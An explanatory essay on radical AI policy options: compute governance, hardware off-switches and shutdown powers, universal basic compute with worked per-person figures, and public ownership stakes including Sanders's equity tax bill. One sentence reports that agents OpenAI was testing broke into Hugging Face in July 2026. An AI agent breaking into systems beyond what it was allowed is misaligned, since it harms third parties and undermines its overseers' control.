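# Radical policy options for advanced AI: compute entitlements, mandatory off-switches and a right to AI

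## Why some proposals go beyond ordinary AI regulation

Most AI policy so far, whether in laws, agreements or company commitments, requires developers to disclose information, test their models and document how they will handle dangers. A smaller group of proposals goes further. Some would give every citizen a guaranteed amount of computing power, a share in the capital of the AI industry, or a right to use AI. Others would build off-switches into chips, models or data centres so that an authorised party could stop them. Still others would let a public authority issue a shutdown order, a legal command to slow, suspend or stop an AI system or the facility that runs it.

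The people behind these ideas have different fears, and some of the ideas conflict, but many apply to the hardware that AI runs on.

### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. They measure it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers). An AI chip is a processor made for this work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

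AI uses compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal parameters (weights) using data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that inference across all users takes many times as much compute as training, but any one user needs little hardware for it. So although training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips, people can run it on many small ones.

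Anyone who knows the number of chips in a cluster, their rated speed and the length of a training run can calculate the most computation the run could have used. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at full speed. Real clusters fall short of full speed, so the actual total would be lower.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. If its developer publishes the weights, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run and nobody can reliably recall. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that clearly surpasses the most capable humans at most cognitive work.

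### Why policy so often aims at the hardware

Most later writers who argue for governing AI through compute use the argument set out by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They start with the inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and compute, and the human talent behind all three. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them anywhere, but they cannot copy a chip. Sastry and colleagues then rate each input, and the trained model, on four properties.

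| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. Compute is detectable because frontier work often needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, which use a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell a customer chips, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable, as the sum above suggests. Very few firms make the equipment. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only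 the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. These figures date from 2020 to 2023, and the paper warns that the market could change.

Regulators in most industries police the use of a product rather than its manufacture. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is not enough for AI, because a single copy of a model runs on few enough chips to escape notice, and thieves can steal the weights even of a model its developer never released. Some harms also spread beyond where they start. For example, one user who designs a pathogen with a model's help can pass the design to anyone. Governments already control ingredients whose misuse could be catastrophic, such as nuclear material and the precursors of chemical weapons.

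"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that policymakers can use compute to see who is developing what (visibility), influence who gets to build and use AI (allocation), and respond to violations (enforcement). Ordinary regulation mostly deals with visibility. A compute entitlement, which guarantees each citizen an amount of computing power or AI use, is close to the most extreme form of allocation, and a remote off-switch is close to the most extreme form of enforcement.

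Sastry and colleagues do not prescribe any of these measures. They disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable, say that some still need fundamental research, and warn of lost privacy, leaked commercial and strategic secrets, and too much power for whoever controls the chips. Compute controls also become less effective at restricting a given capability over time, because better algorithms achieve it with less compute and engineers can compress a large model until it runs on ordinary machines. Compute policy is therefore most effective for the next frontier model and less effective for any model after its release, especially if the weights are public.

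### What makes a proposal radical

Ordinary AI regulation includes laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they will handle catastrophic risks. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also calls for reports to a regulator. Other familiar tools include audits by outside experts, government testing of models, whistleblower protections, and voluntary accords in which companies promise to test models before release. The burden on developers is often slight. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that one US reporting rule, which the government has since abandoned, would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months.

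All these tools let the developer keep its chips and models and go on using them. A proposal counts as radical here if it changes who owns or may use AI capacity, or gives someone the power to stop its use, regardless of how strict or costly the proposal is. A demanding audit that ends in a published report is therefore an ordinary tool, but it would become radical if the auditor had authority to halt a training run.

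### Why such ideas gained ground in 2025 and 2026

Some proposals go beyond ordinary AI regulation partly because of what the systems could do. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that frontier systems had progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and that projects of several months would follow if progress continued. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that such systems were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. This is a developer's impression of its own products and should carry less weight than a measurement.

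Winter and Bullock cite reports from the spring of 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They add that a company could probably have legally released such a model without warning. They also note that engineers at some leading laboratories say current models write a clear majority of the code for the next ones, so AI progress could speed itself up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, which made it a practical question who can stop a running system.

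The two families of proposals address different worries. One worry is that if AI does more of the work, income may flow to the few firms that own it, which is why some proposals involve shares and entitlements. The other is that if AI becomes dangerous faster than legislators can act, someone may need a way to stop it that already works.

### OpenAI's paper of April 2026

Both worries appear in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. When the company released the 13-page paper on April 6, 2026, it claimed that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. OpenAI defines superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*.

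The argument is roughly that markets normally do well without much direction, but occasionally a technology creates risks and opportunities that existing institutions cannot handle, and the state then has to build new ones. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes OpenAI's comparison of the present to industrialisation, which in the United States led to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, with their labour protections, safety standards and social insurance. OpenAI thinks the coming change will be faster, and concedes that the gains may be concentrated in a small number of firms "like OpenAI".

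OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas for an open economy and nine for a resilient society. By the test above, few of them are radical. A public wealth fund would change who owns AI capital, and a "Right to AI" would change who may use the technology if it became an enforceable claim. The "model containment playbooks" are plans for coordinated action against a dangerous system already at large, and they fall short of a legal power to shut one down. Most of the other ideas (portable benefits, faster grid construction, audits, incident reports) would extend existing programmes or proposals. The list is therefore largely incremental, although it is introduced with the claim that incremental change will not be enough. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that she had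 heard all of it in the Senate's AI sessions of 2023 and 2024, and that the mechanisms to carry it out were missing.

In a passage relevant to the more radical proposals, OpenAI writes that some systems may need controls for safety, and that broad participation in the economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models. The company can therefore support giving everyone useful AI while restricting who can use the most powerful models.

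OpenAI calls the paper early and exploratory. To support research on these and related ideas, it offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing candidates for the grants. On June 3 it had published a separate public policy agenda with much more conventional headings (frontier safety, youth safety, AI literacy, workforce transition and energy).

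Critics objected to OpenAI's role as the author as much as to the ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that no party has a larger interest in the outcome than OpenAI, though she thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it communications work that gives cover to "regulatory nihilism", because changes this large will not happen unless somebody spends political capital on them. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026), a libertarian response, praised the deregulatory parts and rejected the redistribution.

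Distrusting the people who make the main claim does not refute it. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, disputes the claim directly. It argues that practical reforms, chiefly limiting over-regulation by the states and ensuring enough power for data centres, could manage the transition without upheaval, and that talk of crisis benefits dominant firms. That may be right if AI turns out to be a large but familiar sort of technology. But both reforms make AI easier to build, and neither addresses who owns it or who could stop it, so the argument is convincing only to those who already doubt that these questions will become pressing.

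### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock accept that AI may bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, but they advise against heavy rules for now. Governments would instead build up what they need to regulate well later: reporting duties, whistleblower channels, testing bodies, secure laboratories, expert staff, and legal definitions that an agency can update. The word "radical" in their title refers to the effort governments would put into this preparation. They would spend almost unlimited money and political capital on it while avoiding measures that slow innovation.

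Their best argument is that a bad rule is hard to remove and legislators are poor at guessing where a technology will go, whereas expertise and institutions are useful in almost any future. The US Congress passed an act on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Expertise and institutions take years to build, and a government will need them whether it ends up nationalising AI development or trying to keep it open and decentralised.

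Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, the remaining 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over". For that to hold, the benefit in the good case must be 20,000 times the cost. That is plausible for a testing institute if the stakes are a second industrial revolution. But the same calculation would justify nearly anything, including off-switches, unless something else rules it out. They would rule out measures because of harm to innovation and the danger of abuse, so the dispute is then about which measures pose those risks.

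People who want stronger powers reply that some of the options also take years to build. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, argues that the United States should start at once on a registry of AI chips, with their locations and owners, and on a tested plan for converting data centres so that they can run approved models but cannot train new ones. That plan needs research, trials in small data centres and eventually a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Without it, a government could be sure a site is not training models only by shutting it down, which the companies would fight hard because it would take away their main source of revenue. He thinks delay makes the job harder because the world's stock of chips keeps growing and China is building its own supply chain.

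This reply holds for any feature that has to be built into hardware before it is needed. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip carries an off-switch, that the total stock of chips doubles each year, and that nobody scraps the old ones. After one year half the stock lacks the switch, and after three years an eighth does. But the old chips all still exist, and they may be enough for a dangerous training run. The rollout also can't begin until engineers have a design that works. The reply is much weaker for legal powers, which a frightened legislature can sometimes pass in weeks.

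Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A chip registry gathers information, and research on conversion kits obliges no company to do anything, so both fit with Winter and Bullock's approach. They would probably disagree with Marsh about installing the switches. A dormant statute has no effect until officials, and usually courts, act on it, while a switch in a chip gives power to whoever holds the key from the day the chip ships. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list for a related reason. They point to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, as they see it, the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract. Yet a government might badly need to take the same steps, such as forcing a developer to modify a model, in a real emergency.

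The timing problem looks different for policies that would hand out compute or capital, none of which are on their list. OpenAI holds that choices made soon will shape who benefits for decades. If ownership does settle early, a state that waited for certainty would have to take assets back from people who had come to count on them, which is harder than sharing them out at the start. But acting now carries the same risk as the home-taping law. The state may promise citizens a fixed amount of chips, computing hours or shares in today's leading firms, and then find that the value lies elsewhere.

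## Universal basic compute: a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone

Universal basic compute would give everyone a guaranteed share of computing power. It is modelled on universal basic income, under which the state pays every citizen regular, unconditional cash. Its best-known advocate is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has described the idea several times since 2024, each time slightly differently.

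### Altman's versions, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Altman told the All-In podcast that he wondered whether the future would look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He added that people would own part of the productivity instead of receiving dollars, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail. The idea was a change of emphasis for Altman, who had run a trial that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month in cash.

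Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* was more guarded. He worried that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and said OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. But he added that driving down the cost of AI as far as possible might have the same effect.

Altman put numbers on the idea in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast (This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025)). He imagined that the world could generate 20 quintillion (2 × 10^19) tokens a year, a figure he admitted to making up. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of a word. Twelve quintillion would go to the market as usual, and 8 billion people would split the other eight quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens or pool them for a joint project.

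Altman said this came to a trillion tokens each, but 8 × 10^18 divided by 8 × 10^9 is only a billion. In May 2026 he offered start-ups in the Y Combinator programme $2 million each in tokens in return for a stake. vc.ru's *Глава OpenAI Сэм Альтман предложил действующим участникам YC по $2 млн* cites an estimate by The Information that $2 million buys about a trillion tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5. At that price, $2 per million tokens, a billion tokens a year are worth about $2,000, rather than the $2 million that a trillion would be worth.

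Altman prefers a share of compute to a cheque because he thinks people need agency. He told Von that he could imagine two futures. In one, everybody gets a very capable model for free, and using it makes them richer even though somebody else owns the chips. In the other, AI systems make the most important discoveries and the owners of the chips take most of the value, so society has to find a way to share it. Cash payments could share it, but Altman thinks it would feel bad to live on a dividend while AI does everything, and a slice of the world's AI capacity would at least give people something to direct.

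According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Altman now favours universal basic compute over a fixed cash payment. But that year the newsletter writer Weeks quoted him asking for "collective ownership" that could be "in compute or in equities or something else", so he doesn't seem committed to compute in particular.

Other designs are mostly sketches. UWTV's *The Post-Labor Economy* (2026), an anonymous web page, proposes a monthly quota of computation for each citizen in response to a predicted three-company monopoly on chips. *A Minimalist Framework for Equitable UBI* describes a digital token that a network distributes steadily to anyone who proves they are a unique person. People can spend the token on AI services. A cryptocurrency listed by CoinDesk is called Universal Basic Compute, but traders and AI programs use it to buy and sell computing resources, and it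 is not a citizen's entitlement.

### Choosing a unit

A law would have to define what each person is owed. The obvious unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour, but chips differ and keep improving. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. Analysts therefore convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their performance, and a statute could do the same. UWTV also tries to set a standard unit, but its quota in "exaFLOPS" is confused, because the word normally means a speed of 10^18 operations per second and a quota has to be an amount. If it means 10^18 FLOP, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use it up in about 17 minutes.

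Tokens are easier for most people to use, but a token from a small model costs far less to produce than one from a frontier model. A supplier that owes everybody a billion tokens can save money by switching them to a weaker model, so the law would also have to specify the model's quality.

A percentage of total capacity adjusts automatically as chips improve and multiply, but somebody has to measure the total. The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public counts, which it estimates from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports, as it explains in *AI Chip Sales*. A government could require companies to report, so a percentage is probably the best unit for a long-lived scheme, provided there is some kind of chip registry.

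### How much each person would get

If a scheme sets aside a share s of N chips and divides it equally among P people, each person gets

daily share = s × N × 24 / P chip-hours.

The Decoder reports that Epoch AI, in an estimate published on January 8, 2026, put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If s is 10% and P is 8 billion, each person's daily share is 0.10 × 15,000,000 × 24 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0045 chip-hours, or about 16 seconds of one H100. That is about 1.6 chip-hours a year. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract, but a year's share would be worth about $3.30 at an assumed $2 per H100-hour, or about $6.60 at $4.

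The table's calculation for the United States is based on the assumption that half of the chips are there, and on a population of about 340 million. The table also shows the result if OpenAI alone set aside a tenth of its capacity for its own users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts that capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and the number of users at around one billion.

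| Pool, with 10% set aside | Chips (H100-equivalents) | People | Per person per day | Per person per year | Yearly value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15 million | 8 billion | 16 seconds | 1.6 chip-hours | $3.30 |
| United States, if it has half the chips | 7.5 million | 340 million | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 19.3 chip-hours | $39 |
| OpenAI, for its users | 1.7 million | 1 billion | 15 seconds | 1.5 chip-hours | $3 |

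These figures scale in proportion to their inputs. If three-quarters of the chips were in the United States, the American share would be worth $58. Even if the state took every chip in the country, each person would get only about $390 a year under the first assumption. These estimates are slightly high because Epoch AI counts chips that manufacturers have sold or shipped, some of which won't be running yet, and the formula assumes no downtime.

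Still, $3.30 buys about 1.6 million tokens at the GPT-5 price, or about 3,400 words a day. That is plenty for someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question, but far too little for someone who runs AI agents, which can work for hours and use tokens throughout. The vc.ru article mentions one developer who used 600 billion tokens in a month.

Altman's made-up numbers assume far more computing capacity than exists today. He would set aside 40% of capacity, which today would be worth about $13 a year per person worldwide. The billion tokens he has in mind would be worth $2,000, so at GPT-5's price he is assuming up to about 150 times today's output. That increase may be achievable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would grow 150-fold in between four and five years, even if each chip produced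 no more tokens than now. But it would be hard to expand power grids and chip factories fast enough to sustain that rate.

### Who would supply it and who would pay

Altman has talked as though OpenAI's models would supply the entitlement, but OpenAI owns little of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Much of the world's AI compute serves neither company, so a duty that fell only on the leading developers would miss much of the capacity. A duty on data centre owners would cover more of it. It would also be easier to enforce, because chips are hard to hide.

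A government could pay for the chip time or require owners to hand it over, which would be a tax in kind. Setting aside 10% of the world's chips would cost their owners about $26 billion a year in lost rent at $2 an hour. If governments bought the same chip time at the market price, taxpayers would bear that cost and the owners would gain a large, reliable customer. One Slashdot reader made this objection in 2024, comparing Altman to the farm lobby, which likes welfare programmes that spend money on its products. The objection is a good one if governments pay, but it has little force against an unpaid set-aside.

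Smaller levies would buy little compute. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 88 million megawatt-hours a year. A $5 fee would raise about $440 million, enough to rent less than 0.2% of the chips' time at $2 an hour. Valenti means the fee to be tiny and does not intend it to buy compute, but it shows how expensive even a 10% entitlement is compared with the taxes people currently propose.

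### Selling and saving

Altman has always said that people could resell their share. Most would probably want to, since few people have a use for raw chip time, and the likely buyers are the companies that would have rented those chips anyway. Companies would hand over a tenth of their capacity and then buy it back from the public. This amounts to taxing compute to fund a cash dividend, but with the added complication of a market. The dividend would also be very small. On the numbers above, an American's share for a whole year is worth less than the lowest monthly payment in Altman's cash trial.

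Supporters can reply that the sums are small because AI is still a small part of the economy. If AI did most of the work and renting out AI chips brought in half of national income, a 10% set-aside would be worth 5% of average income to every citizen, which would be a lot of money for the poor. They are right, so the proposal makes more sense as preparation for AGI than as a policy for today. But this does not explain why the state should hand out chip time instead of the same value in cash.

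Banning resale would keep the scheme from turning into cash, but it would make the share worthless to anyone who does not want to use AI. Altman's examples suggest a compromise in which people may donate their share or pool it with others but not sell it. Unofficial sales would still be hard to stop, because a holder could run someone else's job for payment.

Saving compute is harder than selling it because an hour of unused chip time is lost. A citizen who "saves" compute holds a promise of chip time later, which the supplier has to be able to honour. If the scheme sets aside 10% of capacity each month and everyone saves their share for eleven months, then claims it all in the twelfth, the scheme owes 120% of that month's total capacity. Saved compute would need an expiry date or a limit on how much people could claim at once.

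In *Increasing Value From Compute*, Gelfond is more optimistic about stored claims. He thinks cloud computing could back a new form of money, which AI agents in particular would want to hold because compute is their largest operating cost. That may suit agents, but a household has to consider what the claim will be worth in a few years.

### What ageing chips and falling prices do to its value

Whether a compute entitlement keeps its value as chips age depends heavily on the unit in which it is defined. If the state had promised the public a fixed number of chip-hours equal to 10% of the world's capacity at the start of 2025, those chip-hours would have been about 3% of the total by the end of the year, because the stock of compute tripled. Giving people actual chips would be worse, because owners of old chips would have to compete for customers with owners of faster chips that use less power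 for the same work. Promising a percentage of current capacity avoids both problems, but it means that somebody has to buy new chips for the pool, or take them from their owners, every year.

The price of a given level of AI falls even faster, dropping about tenfold every 12 months according to Altman's *Three Observations*. His evidence is that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much steeper than his rule, which would predict a fall of around 30-fold over 18 months, and it is a single comparison chosen by the seller. If the tenfold rule holds, a billion tokens a year from a model as good as GPT-5, worth $2,000 now, would be worth $200 after one year, $20 after two and $2 after three.

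Falling prices would wipe out most of what someone could earn by selling the tokens. Someone who uses them could still do the same work with them, but the guarantee hardly matters if anyone can buy the same thing for $2. Cash, by contrast, would buy more AI as prices fell. The $39 that an American's share is worth would buy about 20 million GPT-5-level tokens today and, after two years of tenfold falls, nearly 2 billion, almost twice the allotment Altman proposed. If prices really fall this fast, cheap AI will provide what the entitlement was meant to, as Altman himself suggested.

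There are two reasons for doubt. First, cheaper tokens do not necessarily mean smaller bills. Morales (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* that Altman acknowledged in June 2026 that companies' spending on tokens had become a serious problem. Spending can rise even as the price of each level of ability falls, if people move to better models and give them longer tasks. Second, a fixed level of ability may be the wrong thing to guarantee. Free access to a three-year-old model is little help to someone competing for work against people with the latest ones. An entitlement that kept up with the frontier would keep its value much longer but cost much more.

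### Compute or cash

Anyone with cash can buy compute, so advocates of universal basic compute have to explain why the state should give people compute instead of cash. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the debate over how to share the gains from AGI (which they define as including full robotics) to the old one over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. They take the benefits of free choice as obvious and list three reasons that could outweigh them: behavioural biases, externalities and economies of scale. They are writing about control over capital, and their reasons are mostly weaker when applied to compute.

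Trammell and Ho use "behavioural bias" to mean that people might save too little of their cash or invest it badly. Compute cannot help with that, since it is a service that people use up. Around a billion people already use OpenAI's products. Others may underestimate AI and buy less of it than is good for them, but a free trial and some training would be a cheaper remedy than a lifelong entitlement. If resale is legal, the people who underestimate AI will also be the first to sell their share of compute.

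The argument from externalities, the effects on other people, is better. Trammell and Ho worry that a few rich owners of autonomous machines could gain undue political influence. Spreading ownership would then protect everyone. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a related argument about access. One person, one vote assumes that citizens have roughly similar powers of reasoning, which stops being true if those powers depend on which model each citizen can run. Voters are affected by each other's judgement, so they have some reason to help pay for each other's AI.

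This seems the best of the three arguments for compute, but it justifies less than Altman proposes. It supports giving everybody enough access to a good model, but not dividing up a fixed percentage of the world's chips or letting people sell their portion. A guaranteed share of compute would also do little about concentrated power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the organisations that control the compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. A citizen with three minutes of chip time a day can ask a model questions, but would have to join with many others to train a different one.

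One data centre can serve millions of people far more cheaply than they could serve themselves, but AI companies already achieve these economies of scale and sell the result by the token or by monthly subscription. To improve on that, the state would have to negotiate a discount that individuals can't get, or keep a reserve for times of shortage. The reserve is the more interesting option because, if chips are scarce, giving everybody cash to buy compute will partly just raise the price, whereas people with a guaranteed quantity will still get their chip time. It is unclear how long such shortages would last. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* predicts that the scarcity of compute will ease over about two decades.

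Supporters might add insurance as a fourth reason. If AI pushes down wages because chips do the work instead, a claim on chips should become more valuable just as people need it. But the gains could also go to model developers, robot makers or landowners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar insurance argument, by Korinek and Lockwood, for universal basic capital, which gives citizens income-producing assets such as shares in AI companies. A broad set of shares covers more of these possibilities than a claim on computing time.

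Universality is also part of the problem, because compute is useful in large amounts and dividing it equally among everyone gives each person very little. *What research commons can learn from UBI* contrasts a cash floor for everyone with free compute for a defined community of researchers. If the same 10% of the world's chips went to 10 million researchers, each would get 3.6 chip-hours a day instead of 16 seconds.

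### Which models, and who answers for misuse

A large model needs several chips for as long as it is loaded, so nobody could run one on their own 16-second share. Some company or public body would have to pool people's shares and run models for them, and the law would have to specify which models. Since OpenAI is open to restricting access to the most powerful ones, an entitlement on its terms would probably cover models somewhat behind the frontier. Open-weight models would give people more choice but would be harder to police.

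When someone uses a company's model directly, the company can refuse dangerous requests and suspend the account. Resale and pooling make this harder because the person who holds the share is no longer the person who uses it. The training run from the introduction, with 10,000 chips working for 100 days, takes 24 million chip-hours, which is a year's share for about 1.2 million Americans in the example above. A buyer could rent the same chip time on the open market for $48 million, so the entitlement creates no new danger in itself. But officials would notice one big contract with a cloud company more easily than 1.2 million small purchases. A workable rule would hold whoever runs the job responsible and require brokers who collect large numbers of shares to check their customers and report them.

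The scheme also has to stop people from claiming twice. Worldcoin, another Altman project, scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique person. Spain, France and Portugal temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and Kenya told it to stop operating. TechSpot expected universal basic compute to face similar scrutiny. A single country could avoid most of this by using its tax or benefit records, but Altman's worldwide version has no such records.

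### Dependence on a private supplier

The remaining objection is that citizens would rely on a company they do not control for their income, or for part of their ability to think and work. The company could raise its prices, change what the model refuses to do, or slow the service for people who are not paying. If it gives away tokens voluntarily, it can also stop whenever it likes. Weeks argues that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxation.

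Legislation would solve that part of the problem, because a statute could make the entitlement enforceable in court and let people spend it with any approved supplier, as they can spend food stamps in different shops. There are few main cloud companies, but they compete, and a citizen who disliked one company's models could take the same chip-hours elsewhere. Governments could also run some of the capacity themselves. The EU already pools publicly owned supercomputers and offers part of their capacity for AI, though *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that both European and American public compute are still far from being governed by their users.

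Vouchers and public suppliers would make it easier for people to leave a bad supplier, but would not give them a say in which models that supplier trains or how it runs them. Yet Altman preferred compute to cash mainly because he thought people should help decide where things go. Under universal basic capital, as Trammell and Ho describe it, citizens can vote as shareholders and collect their dividends even if the company moves abroad. A compute entitlement gives its holder no vote or dividends, and it may be hard to enforce if the company leaves the country.

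## Giving citizens a share in AI companies and capital

The main alternative to a compute entitlement is to give citizens part-ownership of the companies and equipment that earn money from AI, so that they receive some of the returns. They could own these assets together through a state-run public wealth fund, which can pay them dividends, or individually through universal basic capital, which puts shares in each person's name. Altman proposed something like this three years before he talked about universal basic compute.

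### Altman's plan of 2021 and OpenAI's of 2026

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that human labour would produce a shrinking share of value, and that wealth would come mainly from land and companies, especially companies that use AI. He proposed taxing land and companies instead of work. Companies above a certain valuation would give 2.5% of their market value each year to an "American Equity Fund", and Gardels notes that they would pay in shares. The fund could therefore collect from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that makes no profit.

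If each annual payment gives the fund 2.5% of the company in new shares, and nobody sells them, the public would own just under 5% after two years, 22% after ten and half after 28. The other shareholders would still gain if the company's value grew by more than about 2.6% a year.

The public wealth fund proposed in OpenAI's April 2026 paper is vaguer. It would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI by investing in a broad range of long-term assets, including AI developers and the companies that adopt their products, and could pay them the returns directly. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fund it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, notes that the paper also calls for higher taxes on capital without naming a corporate tax rate. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also supports a national fund.

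By 2026 Altman had shifted his support from cash payments to some form of collective ownership. The reported talks with the Trump administration were the first sign of how much of OpenAI he might offer.

### The talks on a 5% stake

On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, Washington would also hold equal stakes in the other leading American developers through a government vehicle. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025.

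Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks calling them very preliminary. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and NBC Palm Springs (2026) expected a deal of this size to need an act of Congress. The administration also seemed undecided about how to hold the shares. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a public wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. No agreement appears to have followed.

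Trump called for a national wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025. But Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

Governments have started buying shares in individual technology companies. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Canada has since said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. Canada's AI minister said the deal gave Canadians "a seat at the table". Both governments wanted a stronger domestic industry more than a dividend for citizens.

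### Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own ten times the share that Altman offered, without paying for it. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, giving the public half of the company and halving each existing owner's percentage stake.

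The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, stresses that the bill would override the boards and shareholder votes that normally control the issue of new shares.

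Later share issues would trigger the tax again. If a company sold 10% of itself to new investors after the public had taken its half, it would also have to issue the public enough shares to keep its stake at 50%, so the earlier private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 40%. That would make it much more expensive to raise money for chips and data centres. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would treat many companies that reincorporate elsewhere as American for tax purposes, particularly if their managers stay in the United States, but it would do less to stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

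Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the public's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit without facing lawsuits from other shareholders. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and with half the votes the commission could block a shareholder resolution, though it could not pass one alone.

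Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Sanders had no official cosponsors in June, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in mid-August.

### What each resident would get

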